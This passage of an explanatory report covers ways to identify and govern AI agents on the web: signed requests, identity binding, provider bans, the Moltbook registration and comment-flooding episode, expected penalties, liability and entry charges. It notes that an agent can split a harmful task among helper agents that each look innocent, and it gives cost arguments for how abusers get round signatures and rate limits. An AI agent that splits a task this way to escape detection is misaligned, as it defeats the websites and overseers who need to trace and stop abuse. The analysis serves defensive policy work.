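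The signature may also cover only the website's name, in which case anyone who copies it can use it to request other pages there until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. According to *web-bot-auth*, an explainer on the standard, Cloudflare recommends about one minute. If someone steals the secret key itself, the operator can stop publishing the matching public key, but websites may keep accepting signatures made with the stolen key until they refresh their stored copies of the public key.

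Meunier and Major acknowledge that a banned operator can start again at a new address. One domain can host any number of these addresses, so a new one may cost nothing. A site could instead treat each domain as a single identity, which would raise the price of a new identity to about $1.

Signatures are more useful for rewarding good behaviour. Suppose a site lets each new domain read 10 pages a day and raises the limit to 10,000 after a month without abuse. An operator with a good record would then risk losing the higher limit by misbehaving. An abuser who bought new domains would pay $1 for 300 pages a month, or 0.33 cents per page, about 33 times the 0.01 cents assumed earlier for a residential proxy. The abuser would therefore save money by sending unsigned requests through the proxy.

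A signature usually identifies the service that runs the agent, not the customer who gave it instructions. The protocol does not cover users' identities, and Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to an individual. Suppose an assistant service has a million customers, and a hundred of them use it to scrape a site heavily. The site can limit the whole service, which also affects the other 999,900 customers. The service then has a good reason to find the hundred, and can use its account records to do so.

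The IETF, which develops internet standards, has a companion proposal called *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026). It would let operators publish a description of each agent, including its purpose and expected request rate. A site could then treat an agent that far exceeded its stated rate as suspicious, though an operator could state a high rate from the start.

### Agent identifiers and legal identities

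Chan and colleagues propose going further and linking an agent to a person or company that the law can reach, which they call identity binding. They compare it to a car's number plate, which lets the authorities find the driver without revealing the driver's identity to everyone on the road. A trusted intermediary could hold the operator's name and reveal it only when someone is harmed. A personhood credential might be enough for people who only need to show that a real person is responsible.

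They also propose a separate identifier for each running copy of an agent. Two copies of the same model can have different users, tools and instructions, so a site may want to block one without blocking the other. An agent can also divide a harmful task among several helper agents, each doing something that looks innocent. An identifier that links the helpers to the original agent would make this easier to detect.

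*Binding Agent ID* (2025) goes furthest in linking an agent to its operator. It describes a prototype that checks the operator's biometrics, such as a fingerprint or face, and produces a cryptographic proof of which program the agent ran. This could stop someone from registering a harmless agent and then substituting another. But knowing that the right program ran does little to help predict what a language model will do with a new instruction.

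Certificates could give websites more information, such as which tools an agent can use or how closely a person supervises it, but their value depends on the certifier. Chan and colleagues point to TRUSTe, the organisation that checked senders for Bonded Sender. It also certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, possibly because the worst sites had the most to gain from a certificate.

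A website could also give agents a separate entrance, or agent channel, with simpler pages and higher rate limits. It could close that entrance during an attack without shutting out human visitors. But agents would have to choose to use it. In 2025, Chan and colleagues thought that websites should open these channels soon, while agents still struggled with pages designed for people. Agents have since become much better at using those pages, so the higher limits probably now attract them more than the simpler pages do.

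### Limits and bans by model providers

Model providers can see abuse that individual website operators can't. If an agent sends one fraudulent message to each of 10,000 businesses, each business sees only one message, but the provider may see 10,000 similar requests from one account. The provider can stop them all by closing that account.

Providers already limit how much each customer can use, run filters that block some dangerous requests, and ban accounts. Like other limits on accounts, these measures are weaker when customers can get new accounts. When Anthropic banned fraudulent accounts that were collecting Claude's answers, a reseller replaced them. Checking new customers' identities makes replacing accounts more expensive, but it also puts off honest customers.

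Providers also earn money from the tokens that abusers buy, while other people bear most of the harm. A provider that bans a customer spending $1,000 a month gives up that income. It has more reason to ban abusers if websites start refusing its agents, or if the law makes it pay for some of the damage.

None of these measures applies to someone running an open-weight model on their own hardware, because there is no account to close and the operator can remove any filter. The phishing system that Czybik and colleagues built ran this way. For tasks that only the strongest models can do, provider limits may still help until open-weight models can do them too.

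Many abusers would have to rent hardware, so cloud companies could also enforce rules. Chan and colleagues suggest that auditors could check whether a cloud company runs only agents that meet certain safety standards. They note that this might achieve little if many people modify and run their own agents. A cloud company would also have to inspect what its customers run, which many businesses would not accept.

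### Moltbook's agents and owners

Moltbook, the social network for agents, opened in January 2026 with almost no limits on registration. Wiz found that Moltbook's 1.5 million agents belonged to 17,000 owners, an average of 88 each. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that anyone could have registered millions more with a short script.

That average is a poor guide to how people used the network. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reports that Gal Nagli, the Wiz researcher who examined the database, had used an agent to register a million accounts. These probably made up most of the 1.5 million. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found only about 185,000 agents that had posted or commented, and Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found 55,932 over fourteen days.

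| What is counted | Agents | Average per owner |
|---|---|---|
| All registered agents | 1,500,000 | 88 |
| Without Nagli's million | 500,000 | 29 |
| Active agents, *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* | 185,000 | 11 |
| Active agents, Li | 55,932 | 3 |

The last column divides each count by 17,000. The lower rows are rough because the counts come from different dates and some owners may have had no active agents. Registrations kept growing, and TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* puts the claimed total at about 2.8 million by the time Meta bought the network.

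Li found that four accounts wrote 131,399 of 405,707 comments, or 32%, almost all of them on 5 February. When two of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person controlled all four, but the paper's analysis of the text suggests either several operators or deliberately varied instructions. The four accounts' share of comments later fell to 0.5%, which Li attributes to action by the platform.

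A limit of 50 comments a day per account would have held these four accounts to a combined 200 a day. But the operator could have matched their actual total in one day with only about 2,400 accounts, and accounts on Moltbook were free. At 30 cents each, they would have cost about $700.

It was also hard to tell whether a person or the agent had decided what to post. Many of the agents wake on a schedule, every four hours or more, so Li treated regular posting as a sign that an agent was acting alone and irregular posting as a sign that a person was prompting it. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15% were regular and 55% irregular. A shutdown of about 44 hours provided some support for this method. Owners had to reconnect their agents afterwards, and 88% of the agents that returned in the first six hours were irregular posters. But an unreliable computer or a randomised schedule could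 also make an agent's posts irregular.

Moltbook's records could not have shown who was to blame either. Wiz found that the site had exposed the secret keys of every registered agent, so anyone could have posted as someone else's agent. Fining the registered owner might have punished a person whose key had been stolen.

### Expected penalties

In 1968, the economist Gary Becker analysed crime as a choice in which people compare what they gain with what they expect to lose. The expected penalty is the chance of being caught, *d*, multiplied by the sanction, *L*. In this model, abuse stops paying when

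$$d \times L > \text{profit}$$

Better identification of operators reduces the fine needed to deter abuse. Suppose a phishing campaign of 100,000 emails makes a profit of 29 cents per email, or $29,000 in total. If the operator has a 10% chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed $290,000. At a 1% chance, it has to exceed $2.9 million.

The deterrent effect of a fine is limited by what the operator can pay. An operator with $20,000 can lose only that much to a $290,000 fine, so a 10% chance of being fined is an expected loss of only $2,000. Prison can deter people without money, but only if the police can reach them. A deposit or compulsory insurance avoids part of the problem by securing the money in advance.

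Existing law reaches some operators. Chan and colleagues cite an American case in which someone used AI-generated music and fake accounts to defraud Spotify of millions of dollars. That person clearly intended the fraud, but the law is less settled when an agent does something its operator neither wanted nor expected. *AI Identity*, a review published in April 2026, found that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents. The European Union's AI Act classifies systems by risk but doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its instructions.

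Liability can still influence operators who mean no harm. Suppose each run of an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $50,000 of damage, for an expected damage of $50. Monitoring costs $20 per run and prevents 80% of the damage, reducing the expected damage by $40. Operators save money by buying the monitoring only if liability makes them pay for more than half of the damage.

A court could apply strict liability, which makes operators pay for the damage their agents cause, however careful they were. For example, if monitoring costs $20 per run and a careful operator still expects to pay $10 per run in damages, the operator would stop running agents for tasks worth less than $30. Under a negligence rule, operators pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. This is easier on careful operators, but courts would have to decide what reasonable supervision of an agent involves.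 Under either rule, courts may also have to divide responsibility between the person who gave the instructions, an employer and the company that supplied the agent.

### Congestion and entry charges

Even agents that break no rules can overload a market. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to make it cheaper to search for products, negotiate and write contracts. They also expect congestion, and they expect sellers to do more to make their prices hard to compare. They leave open whether people will be better off overall.

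A simple model shows how cheap applications create congestion. Suppose a job is worth $200 to whoever gets it, and every applicant has the same chance. People keep applying until the expected gain equals the cost of an application:

$$\frac{\$200}{n} = \text{cost}, \qquad n = \frac{\$200}{\text{cost}}$$

If applying for a job takes $2 worth of effort, 100 people apply. If an agent can write the application for 2 cents, 10,000 apply. If each application costs 10 cents to read, the employer's reading costs for that one job rise from $10 to $1,000.

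An entry charge of $1.98 would bring the number of applicants back to 100. Each applicant would again pay $2 in total, but $198 would go to the employer instead of being spent on writing applications. In practice, some of the extra applicants will be better qualified than the first hundred. The charge also favours people who can afford it. Galdin and Silbert found a much smaller increase on Freelancer.com, roughly a doubling, but workers there still spent about a minute on each application.

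Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to make identity checks cheaper. If checking an operator costs $5, a market won't do it for a $10 sale. If the cost falls to 5 cents, a market could identify the operator even in small transactions, so the buyer would have someone to hold responsible.

Markets could also reduce congestion without charging anyone. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market in which the shippers' agents are given information about carriers' capacity, so that they can avoid carriers that are already full. This helps only where agents gain from going elsewhere. The paper also cites an experiment by Liu, Shang and Jin in which well-meant rules made a market of agents work worse, so designers should test an entry charge before relying on it.

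### What is in use

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Who can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Filters, usage limits and bans by model providers | In use | Users of open-weight models, and people who keep replacing accounts |
| Signed requests | Cloudflare checks them, but the standard is still a draft | Anyone who doesn't sign |
| Cards stating an agent's purpose and request rate | Draft | Operators who make false statements |
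| Identifiers for individual agents, linked to a legal identity | Proposals and prototypes | Thieves who steal an identifier |
| Liability rules written for autonomous agents | None found by April 2026 | Operators without assets or beyond the courts' reach |

According to *web-bot-auth*, the working group for the signed-request standard had planned to submit its specifications for approval by 30 April 2026, but the protocol was still a draft in September. Some ordinary identity checks already apply to agents. For example, banks have to verify their customers' identities, so a payment from an agent's bank account can usually be traced to a person or company.

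### Gatekeepers, anonymity and useful agents

Anyone can publish a key for Web Bot Auth without permission, so the standard doesn't require a central gatekeeper. Whoever decides how to treat an unfamiliar key holds the power. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google. Cloudflare also checks signatures for the many websites it protects and collects payments from crawlers on their behalf. If its default settings favoured well-known services, a new search company might not get the access it needed to build a good record.

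Linking agents to people would also make anonymous activity harder. Chan and colleagues warn that this could discourage whistleblowers and people with unpopular ideas, and could endanger anyone whose identity leaked. Even without a name attached, a permanent identifier would let anyone who obtained the logs see which services an agent used and choose the most valuable targets for an attack.

Useful agents may lose access as well. A blind person might run a small home-made agent that reads web pages aloud and doesn't sign its requests. A website can't refuse all unsigned requests, because ordinary browsers don't sign theirs either, so it still has to guess which unsigned visitors are bots and will sometimes be wrong. Letting unsigned visitors read at an ordinary human pace, perhaps 60 pages an hour, and requiring a signature only above that would do less harm. The home-made agent could then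 keep working, but a scraper could also stay under the limit by spreading its requests over thousands of household connections.
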